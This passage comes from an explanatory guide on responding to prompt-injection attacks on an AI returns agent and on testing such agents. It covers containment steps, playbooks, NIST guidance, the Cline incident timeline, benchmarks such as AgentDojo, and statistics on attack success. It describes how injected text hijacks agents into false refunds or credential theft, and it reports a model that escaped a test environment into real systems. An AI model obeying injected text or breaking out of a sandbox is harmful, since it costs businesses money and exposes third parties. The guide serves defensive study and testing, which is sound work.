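| Largest tolerable loss | £500 from faint changes; £100 per customer in 90 days from faked damage |
| Recovery deadline | Automatic approval off within 30 minutes of the alarm; clerks judging photographs within 1 hour; retrained classifier within 5 working days |
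| Trusted state to return to | The current classifier if it has never trained on an altered photograph; otherwise the last version from before the attacker's first claim |
| What the shop must keep | The original file, classifier version, score and decision for every claim, for 2 years |
| Repairs | Block known altered pictures; review similar and linked claims; cancel or reclaim false refunds; correct the training labels; retrain and compare with the old version on each type of product and attack |
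| What nobody can undo | Money the attacker has withdrawn, and goods he has kept or sold |
| Person responsible | Head of customer service; the duty clerk at night |
| Test | In a copy of the system, a tester with full access to the classifier alters photographs of intact goods and submits them from several accounts at the highest permitted rate. Pass: losses stay at or below £500, staff raise the alarm within 24 hours and find every false claim, and none of the pictures works after recovery |

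## Responding to an attack in progress

The requirement entries set deadlines and name someone who may stop the agent, but the duty clerk also needs to know what to do first when an alarm sounds. She will have to act before anyone understands the attack. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, that finding out why an AI system went wrong can take weeks. Brennen recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, describing what to do with the system during those weeks.

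### From alarm to restored service

Suppose the alarm for refunds without photographs goes off. The clerk confirms that something is wrong by comparing a few of the refunds with the order records. She shouldn't ask the agent, because a hijacked agent may give a convincing but false explanation. She also doesn't have to establish that there is an attacker, because her next step is the same either way. A faulty update could cause the same false refunds, and Brennen cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker.

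She freezes the queue of held refunds, then switches off the refund tool. Refunds already wait 24 hours, so an hour's freeze does little harm, delaying honest customers by an hour at most. She should leave the agent's session and notes alone for now, because cleaning them would destroy evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry group, lists resetting an agent's memory as one way to contain an attack, but advises making forensic copies first.

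The payment log shows that the agent requested 18 refunds but not why. To find out, investigators need everything the model read and wrote. Most of the items below come from the Coalition's framework.

| What to save | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| The model's name, version and settings | The provider may since have updated the model, and a test on another version proves little |
| The full context: system prompt, ticket, retrieved pages and notes | The attacker's text could be in any of them |
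| The model's exact output | A second run may produce different text |
| Every tool call, with its contents and result | Staff have to reverse each false action |
| The time, session number and account behind each request | Staff can match the agent's log with those of the payment company and the email server |
| Copies of the notes, the search index and any model files the shop holds | Repairs will change them |

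Keeping all these records conflicts with privacy, because tickets contain names and addresses. Microsoft notes that systems designed to protect privacy by default leave investigators with less complete records. The Coalition recommends deciding how long to keep each kind of data during the system's design. The shop could keep full records for a fixed period and let only a few people open them.

Finding the cause is harder than with ordinary software because a language model's output varies. Microsoft points out that a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. Suppose the hidden paragraph hijacks the agent in one run out of five. If an engineer replays the ticket five times in a copy of the system, there is a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>) that she never sees the attack, and she may wrongly conclude that the ticket is harmless. With 14 replays, she has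 a better than 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, there may be no single cause, since training data, retrieved documents and the customer's text can produce a fault together.

Staff may want another language model to read the logs, but the logs contain the attacker's instructions. The Coalition warns that attackers can target such tools and suggests running the tools in isolation. The tool also shouldn't be able to change the evidence or send messages.

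To remove the cause, staff have to delete the attacker's text everywhere the system saved it, fix the weakness that let it work, and revoke any credential the attacker may have copied. They can then restore the clean copies named in the requirement entry and replay the attack. If 300 replays all fail, the success rate for that exact text is probably below 1%, but a reworded version may still work.

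The Coalition recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and management approval at the main stages. The returns agent could repeat its phased deployment, starting with drafts only. For the first month, the shop could set the alarm at five refunds instead of ten and search new tickets for the attacker's wording, accounts and bank cards. If the false note reappears, that means staff missed a copy.

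Organisations must report some breaches before they finish repairs. The Coalition notes that EU law and the laws of all 50 US states require notice of certain breaches of personal data, often to strict deadlines, and that a leaked address may count. It assigns outside announcements to the communications team and makes the legal team accountable for them. It also recommends holding a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident, and sharing the lessons with other defenders after removing personal data.

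### Graded responses

Switching off one tool may be enough to respond to the 2 a.m. alarm, but other attacks require more than that. The returns desk has five possible responses, which it can use separately or together.

| Response | When to use it | Who or what may trigger it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one tool | The agent misuses that tool, for example by requesting refunds without photographs | Software or the duty clerk | Clerks do that part of the work |
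| Make the agent read-only | The agent misuses several tools, or saves a false note | Software or the duty clerk | Clerks also write the replies and notes |
| Revoke credentials | Someone outside the system may have a copy | Software for single-ticket tokens; the duty clerk for the rest | Other programs that use the same credential stop too |
| Fall back to fixed rules or staff | Even the agent's answers are unreliable | Duty clerk | Rules handle parcels that the courier lists as lost, and clerks handle everything else |
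| Stop everything | Customers' data is leaking, or staff can't tell what the attacker controls | Duty clerk | No customer can return anything |

Removing an agent's refund tool stops the agent from paying refunds, but an attacker who has copied the tool's credential can still pay them until responders revoke the credential.

Software may restrict the agent's powers, but only a person should restore them. In the Coalition's sample table of responsibilities, engineers take a model offline and consult the legal team, and an incident commander is accountable. Consultation is reasonable for a planned shutdown, but a fast attack on the returns desk can cost £17 a minute, so the clerk should act first and tell the lawyers afterwards.

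A restriction is worth its cost if

chance that the attack is real × loss prevented per hour > cost of the restriction per hour.

The returns desk receives about five small claims an hour, and a clerk needs five minutes for each. Switching off the refund tool therefore adds 25 minutes of work an hour, which costs £6.25. A fast attack takes up to £1,000 an hour, so the shop should switch off the tool if the chance of a real attack is above one in 160. For a slow attack that takes £200 an hour, the threshold is one in 32. Even an alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten would justify switching it off. Acting quickly is less urgent because refunds are held for 24 hours, and staff can cancel any that haven't gone out. Stopping everything costs far more, so it needs stronger evidence.

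An attacker can also set off alarms on purpose. Suppose the software stopped the whole agent whenever an input filter found an injection, and staff took two working days to restore it, as the requirement entry allows. One crude injection every two days would keep the agent out of service permanently. The shop would have to pay for ten extra hours of clerks' work a day, at almost no expense to the attacker.

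Automatic responses should therefore start with the ticket and account that caused the alarm. If the filter catches an injection before the agent has acted on it, the software should hold that ticket and leave the agent running. It should remove a tool only when the agent has misused it. An attacker who can make the agent misuse a tool can still trigger the tool's removal, but in that case the shop needs the tool removed. The fallback must also be at least as hard to cheat as the agent, or attackers could get paid by provoking a shutdown and then cheating the fallback.

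Sometimes it is better to watch an attacker for a while before stopping them. Brennen lists the choice between watching and stopping an attacker among the topics that a response policy should cover. With the refund queue frozen, the shop could let the agent run for another hour to see which other accounts make the same false claims. It shouldn't do this if the agent might be sending out customers' data.

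### The Coalition's playbooks

The Coalition's framework includes sample playbooks, which set out the response to a particular attack step by step. The one for prompt injection works like this:

1. Software scans users' input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. If it finds none, the playbook ends.
2. If the injection is in a user's input, the software suspends that session and asks a person to review it. If it is in a retrieved web page, the software filters the page, ranks it lower or removes it. If it is in the agent's configuration, the software takes the agent offline for a security review.
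3. The software alerts the security team and sends them a record of what happened.
4. It logs the full details of the incident.

This would be a proportionate response to the hidden paragraph, because it would suspend one customer's session and leave the agent available to everyone else. But the playbook relies on known templates, and many of Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks didn't resemble them, so an alarm about the agent's actions should start it too. The playbook also ends without cancelling any refunds, checking the agent's notes or revoking credentials. The framework's general plan includes replacing keys, and a separate playbook deals with poisoned memory, but a team that followed only this playbook would miss necessary work.

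The playbook for poisoned retrieval covers false tags. Tags are labels that help a search system decide which items to show, and a dishonest seller might use false ones to make a rival's product harder to find.

1. Software checks new tags for unexpected meanings and for their effect on what users see.
2. If a tag looks suspicious, the software temporarily removes the item from the search index.
3. The people who maintain the tags review them, then delete, correct or approve them.
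4. The software computes new embeddings for the approved items and rebuilds the index.
5. It logs the attempt.

The same steps would suit a false page in the shop's policy store. It makes sense to remove the page before staff review it, so that the agent can't use it while they decide. The page might turn out to be the shop's real rule on phones, so the agent should pass phone returns to a clerk until the review is finished. The shop would also have to search for answers and notes that had already used the page.

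Both playbooks use CACAO, a format designed to let security software run playbook steps automatically. However, they contain a "decision" step that isn't in the framework's list of CACAO step types, so a team would probably have to rewrite them before software could run them.

### NIST's guidance

The Coalition based its framework on *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, NIST's general guide to incident response, written by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues and finalized in April 2025. The previous version treated incident response as a separate cycle, while the new one spreads it across the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Preparation therefore becomes part of everyday risk management. For example, an inventory of models belongs under "identify", and responders need one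 to know which version of the classifier was running during an attack.

NIST's guide describes the outcomes that any organisation should achieve, while the Coalition's framework adds guidance on what to log and how to contain an attack on each kind of AI system. For instance, a system with memory may need its sessions isolated, and one that retrieves documents may need a source quarantined. An organisation still has to set its own deadlines and loss limits. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, included updating the guide in its list of future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the US government now prefers to "AI".

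NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, recommends ten voluntary practices for agents that take significant actions without instruction from anyone, especially during training and testing. A footnote treats actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, so a hijacked returns agent falls outside its definition of an incident. The document is still a useful template, with five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report). Its single practice for recovery is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the NIST, NSA and CISA document also calls for policies on when to shut a model down, and for executives to hear the risks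 and then help decide whether to restart it.

The returns desk could adopt similar conditions. The agent would restart only when

- staff have tried every old credential and the system has refused it;
- the notes, policy pages and session all come from clean copies;
- replays of the attack fail, and the payment limits pass their test; and
- the head of customer service has read a list of what staff still don't know and has approved the restart.

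Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies' practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The practices are mainly for organisations that train, test or deploy agents, though they tell those organisations to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for their reports. A company broken into by somebody else's agent needs its own plan. In a self-check, the training organisation SANS asks whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers.

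### The Cline release, by the clock

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with millions of installations. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), in December 2025 the company set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so an instruction hidden in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The agent had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache of stored files with the software that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could tamper with the cache to steal the credentials for publishing Cline.

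The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw that month. His *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) gives a dated record of his dealings with the company. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) describes how the security company StepSecurity spotted the false release. The table combines the three accounts, with times in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
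| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan makes three more attempts to reach Cline and receives only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the agent and starts replacing credentials, but it deletes the wrong token for npm, a public library of software packages |
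| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and Khan warns the company |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which also installs another program, OpenClaw |
| 17 February, 11:40 | StepSecurity's software flags the release |
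| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 19:30 | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated, according to its email to Khan. It revokes the right token the same day |

Cline's own detection failed, even though the company had a precise warning 39 days before it acted and anyone could see the failed jobs, as Khan did. He advised removing the agent's ability to run commands or write files. Doing that on 1 January would have done Cline little harm, even if the warning had been wrong.

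Cline removed the agent quickly once Khan had gone public, but that couldn't cancel credentials that somebody had already stolen. Cline replaced the credentials for two other distribution channels, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. For npm, staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. That token stayed valid for another eight days, even though Khan had passed on a specific warning. On 11 February Cline also pointed to an audit that had correctly found no unauthorised releases, but the audit couldn't show that a thief could no longer publish one.

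StepSecurity flagged the false release, version 2.3.0, after 14 minutes, largely because an ordinary user account had published it to npm without a cryptographic record of its origin. Cline's automated release system had included that record with earlier versions. Cline took almost eight hours to publish a replacement, and by then people and automated systems had downloaded the false version about 4,000 times.

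The harm could have been much worse. Cline compared the false release with the previous one and found that only the version number and the installation script had changed. Cline considers OpenClaw legitimate and harmless. Likhith calls it dangerous to install without consent, because it is an agent with broad access to a computer's files and commands. Updating Cline didn't remove OpenClaw, so users had to uninstall it separately.

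How the attacker stole the token remains uncertain. Khan considers the agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm that the attacker used it.

Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and removed the shared cache from its publishing jobs. Staff must now test that an old credential no longer works, rather than rely on a management page. Cline also says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

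## Testing whether the defences hold

Cline's staff would have found that the old npm token still worked if they had tried it. The returns desk may have similar faults, such as a refund cap that the payment software doesn't enforce or a backup that won't load. The owner should look for them before an attacker does.

### Seven measures

The usual test of an agent measures only the first of the seven figures below. The results are invented for two versions of the returns desk, each of which can refund up to £1,000 an hour.

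| Measure | What it means | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success without attack | Share of honest tickets settled correctly | 98% | 95% |
| Task success under attack | The same share while attackers are at work | 61% | 90% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal | 12% | 3% |
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action to an alarm that reaches a person | 30 hours | 2 hours |
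| Time to stop | From that alarm to the last harmful action | 4 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Loss before stopping | The most an attacker can take in that time | £34,000 | £2,500 |
| Share of effects reversed | Effects that staff undo, divided by all the attack's effects | 10% | 80% |

A shop that tested only with old tickets would choose version A.

The attack success rate can also mislead on its own, because an agent that shuts down at every alarm may never obey an attacker but is useless to customers. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make the author's email agent, Fiu, reveal a secret file. More than 6,000 emails arrived and none succeeded. But the traffic led Google to suspend Fiu's email account for three days, and processing the emails cost over $500.

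Average detection time can mislead because it leaves out attacks that staff never notice. If staff catch nine test attacks within an hour and never notice the tenth, the average still looks excellent. The shop should instead report the share of all test attacks that staff caught before the deadline.

The percentage of an attack's effects that staff reverse can be high even when the worst harm remains. The hijacked agent described earlier had 20 effects: it made 18 refunds, saved a false note and leaked a customer's address. If staff cancel 15 refunds and delete the note, they have reversed 80% of the effects, but the address is still in the attacker's inbox. The shop should list irreversible effects separately.

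### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo, the test set that Zhou and colleagues used to compare CaMeL with Elba, measures the first three of these figures. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how it works and counts more than 900 cases. A case runs like this:

1. The software sets up a simulated workplace in one of four areas: office work, banking, travel or Slack. The agent reads and changes it through tools.
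2. The software pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server.
3. It puts the attacker's text where a stranger's text would naturally appear, for example in the body of an email.
4. The agent carries out the user's task.
5. Ordinary code inspects the workplace afterwards, to see whether the summary reached the team leader and whether the calendar entries left.

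Each run gives one result for the task and another for the attack. Code that scores a run gives the same verdict every time, which a language model judge might not, but the code detects only the harm that its author thought to check for.

AgentDojo also tests whether an agent can achieve each attacker's goal when the user asks for it directly. Without this check, an agent could seem to resist an injection that targets the calendar only because it can't use the calendar.

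The original paper acknowledges that its attacks were relatively simple and that it covered only text. Its scores also cover only the agent's run, so they don't measure how soon a person would have noticed the attack or how much of its effect staff could have reversed.

### What later benchmarks add

Several newer benchmarks set longer and less predictable tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, whose shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks require agents to change their plans as they work. Some of the instructions that agents find during these tasks are helpful. A returns agent might similarly need to follow a courier's directions for reporting a lost parcel. A defence that ignored all instructions in retrieved text would resist injections but fail such a task. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses jobs such as analysing a bond portfolio and models its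 attacks on real attacks. It checks for serious consequences, including ransomware.

Other tests use subtler attacks. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), the planted text tampers with the user's task instead of replacing it. At the returns desk, a false delivery date could make an expired claim look valid. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* describes a public contest in which attackers had to hijack an agent and hide this from its user. They made over 272,000 attempts, and no model resisted all of them.

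Contests matter because participants invent new attacks. A fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and *AutoPI* (2026) notes that adaptive tests have repeatedly contradicted the resulting scores, as Nasr and colleagues' attacks on 12 defences did. NIST similarly concluded from its own experiments on hijacking agents that evaluations need to adapt and that developers should keep improving the shared test sets.

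In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defender's reply and changes its approach in the next round. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first turn, so a single-turn test would have made every defender look almost perfectly safe, whatever happened in later rounds.

Adaptive tests can still give unfair comparisons between models. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan used an attacking agent called Shade. The testers collected 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents, replayed each on the new model from the point where the injection appears, and checked whether the model carried out the attacker's goal. The report advises caution because a model may behave unexpectedly when it takes over another model's run. Shade had also been trained against Anthropic's Claude models, so it might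 do worse against another company's model simply because it had not been trained against one.

### Changing one factor at a time

To find out what makes an agent safer, a tester should change one thing and keep everything else the same. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that combines this approach with adaptive attacks. Salbego founded and runs ClawSecure, which sells security for agents, and so has a commercial interest in how serious the problem appears.

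Suppose the shop is considering a new model and an input filter, and measures these attack success rates.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 8% |
| New model | 5% | 4% |

The new model alone brings the rate down from 20% to 5%. If the shop introduced the model and the filter at once, it would see the rate fall to 4% and might give the filter much of the credit.

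The table also shows a weakness of changing one factor at a time. The filter stops 12 in every 100 attacks with the old model but only one with the new model, so a result from one model may not apply to another. Testing every combination avoids this problem, but five factors with two settings each already produce 32 combinations.

Adaptive attacks make it harder to compare versions of a system because the attacker writes different texts for each one. A fairer test than reusing old texts, which would stop the attacker from adapting, is to let it write new ones with the same method, number of attempts and computing budget against each version.

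### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
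|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports on a spring 2025 contest in which nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents 1.8 million times. About 62,000 attacks (3.4%) succeeded, and every agent failed at least once. At that average success rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

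### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose the shop runs 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a rare success may simply not have occurred yet. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with the result, the shop looks for the *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 1%.

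The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. When *n* trials produce no successes, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

Many published tests are much smaller. With 40 trials, the same formula gives a limit of 7.2%. *DefenseComposer* (2026), which tests each combination of settings 40 times, gives a limit of 8.8% for a result of zero because it uses a slightly more cautious formula.

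The shop can also start from a decision and work out how many trials it needs. The £50 refund ceiling pays for itself if attacks succeed about once every four years. At 500 malicious tickets a year, that is one success in 2,000 tickets, or 0.05%. To show that the rate is below this, the shop would need about 6,000 independent trials without a success.

### When attempts are not independent

Irarrázaval's challenge produced about that many failures, but they weren't independent trials. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. When several emails arrived in one batch and the first were obvious attacks, Fiu treated the rest with more suspicion, so Irarrázaval had to start giving it each email in a fresh context. After about 500 emails, Fiu also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. A real attacker might send a single careful email on a day when no other attacks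 had made Fiu suspicious.

Attackers could also learn little from Fiu, because it had instructions not to reply. Willison (2026) sees the result as a sign that training has made injections much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed than the formula for repeated attempts suggests. Suppose his first attempt has a 1% chance of working and each failure makes the next attempt 5% more likely to work, giving chances of 1%, 1.05%, 1.10% and so on. Over 50 attempts, his chance of succeeding at least once is about 88%, compared with about 39% if he learned nothing. The zero-failure calculation is also unreliable here, because testing 300 first attempts provides little evidence about an attacker's fiftieth.

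Repeating the same attack also inflates the number of trials. If the shop tries ten texts 30 times each, and each text either always works or never does, the 300 runs contain only ten independent results. If none succeed, the upper limit on the chance that a new text works is about 26% instead of 1%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same one many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

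Testing in many industries doesn't guarantee varied attacks either. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes an analysis of 1,433 winning attacks from a contest, many of which used the same forms of persuasion in different settings. Zou says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks on one model also work on others. The shop should therefore group its test attacks by how they work and count the groups as well as the runs.

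### Starting from a hijacked agent

A test that assumes the injection has already succeeded avoids all of these uncertainties. The requirement entry includes a simple version, in which a script requests £50 refunds as fast as it can. A fuller test would give a person the agent's tools and credentials for a day and ask them to do as much harm as possible. They might try to open another customer's order, send a message to an outside address, or save a note that survives recovery. The shop would record the money paid out, the customers exposed and the effects that remained after staff had finished the recovery.

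The copy used for this test needs a fake payment company, invented customers and no route to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and broke into three organisations' real systems.

### Timing discovery, restoration and shutdown

To measure how long staff take to find poisoned data, a tester can plant a harmless false record in the live system. For example, a tester at a shop that has never sold accordions could add a policy page stating that accordions need no inspection. The clerks shouldn't know when the page will be added, but one engineer should know exactly where it is, to keep it out of next month's training data.

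Planting a single false page reveals little, because a clerk may find it by luck. Even if staff find all ten planted pages within 24 hours, the calculation for zero failures shows that they could still miss up to 26% of such pages. The tester should also vary where the pages are planted, since staff may find a false page in the policy store but never check customers' notes.

A restoration test should use both an old backup and last night's, because the shop may need notes from months ago that its current software can no longer read. Staff should restore each backup on a separate system and time how long it takes to return to normal service. They should then check that the planted record is gone and that recovery hasn't repeated any refunds, and count any legitimate changes that are missing. If they restore notes from three weeks ago and can't rebuild the ones made since, customers lose three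 weeks of genuine agreements.

The shutdown rehearsal should happen at night, with the duty clerk who would receive the alarm and no manager to ask. The time to stop runs until the last false refund is sent, which may be after the clerk presses the button because queued requests may still go through.

The shop can put the measured times into its loss formula. If the clerk takes two hours to stop the agent instead of half an hour, the largest loss without the refund hold rises from £3,500 to £5,000. That exceeds the limit in the requirement entry, so the shop has to lower the refund rate or speed up the shutdown.

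### Few published results

Organisations have published very few results from drills like these. *Misuse-Resilience Testing*, a short guide from the research organisation RAND, describes resilience testing as including simulated incidents and automatic recovery, but gives no results. It lists tools such as Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which deliberately shuts down running servers. The shop could use such a tool to check that clerks can take over when the agent crashes, but a crash is much easier to notice than a false refund.

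Researchers have tested parts of the process in laboratories. Zhou and colleagues tested containment by simulating a fully hijacked model, and Wu and colleagues tested recovery by interrupting workflows. Neither study measured how long a whole organisation takes to restore service after an attack begins. Cline's incident provides real times, but for only one company, and it was not a planned test.

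Ordinary failures suggest that detecting a problem often leads to no useful response. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty information or change. In 72%, the agents had evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases none of them acted on it. The sample contained only failed runs, so it left out any cases in which the agents recovered.

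### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested, so the shop should repeat the relevant tests whenever it makes one of these changes.

| Change | New risk | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model, or a new version of it | Different attacks may work, and the agent may use its tools differently | Task success and adaptive attacks |
| Tool | A hijacked agent can do something it couldn't do before | Hijacked-agent test with all the tools, and reversal of the new tool's actions |
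| Permission | The same attack may cause a larger loss | Hijacked-agent test and loss calculation |
| Data source | The attacker has another place to put text or poison | Injections and planted records in that source, and restoration of it |

A new duty clerk or payment company is also a reason to rehearse the shutdown again.

A company that rents its model may not notice when the provider changes it. The company can check for changes by running the same set of attacks every night, although a fixed set overstates how safe the system is. If the number of successful attacks rises from none in 300 to six, something has probably gone wrong, and staff can run the full tests.

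The shop should also test on a schedule, because attackers improve even when the system stays the same. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) covers an industry report that recommends a new audit every quarter. The report argues that some kinds of agent have few published vulnerabilities only because researchers haven't looked at them closely yet. The article also quotes a warning that a deployed agent's security often differs from that of the vendor's default version. The shop therefore needs to test its agent with its own tools, permissions and data, even if the vendor has a certificate.
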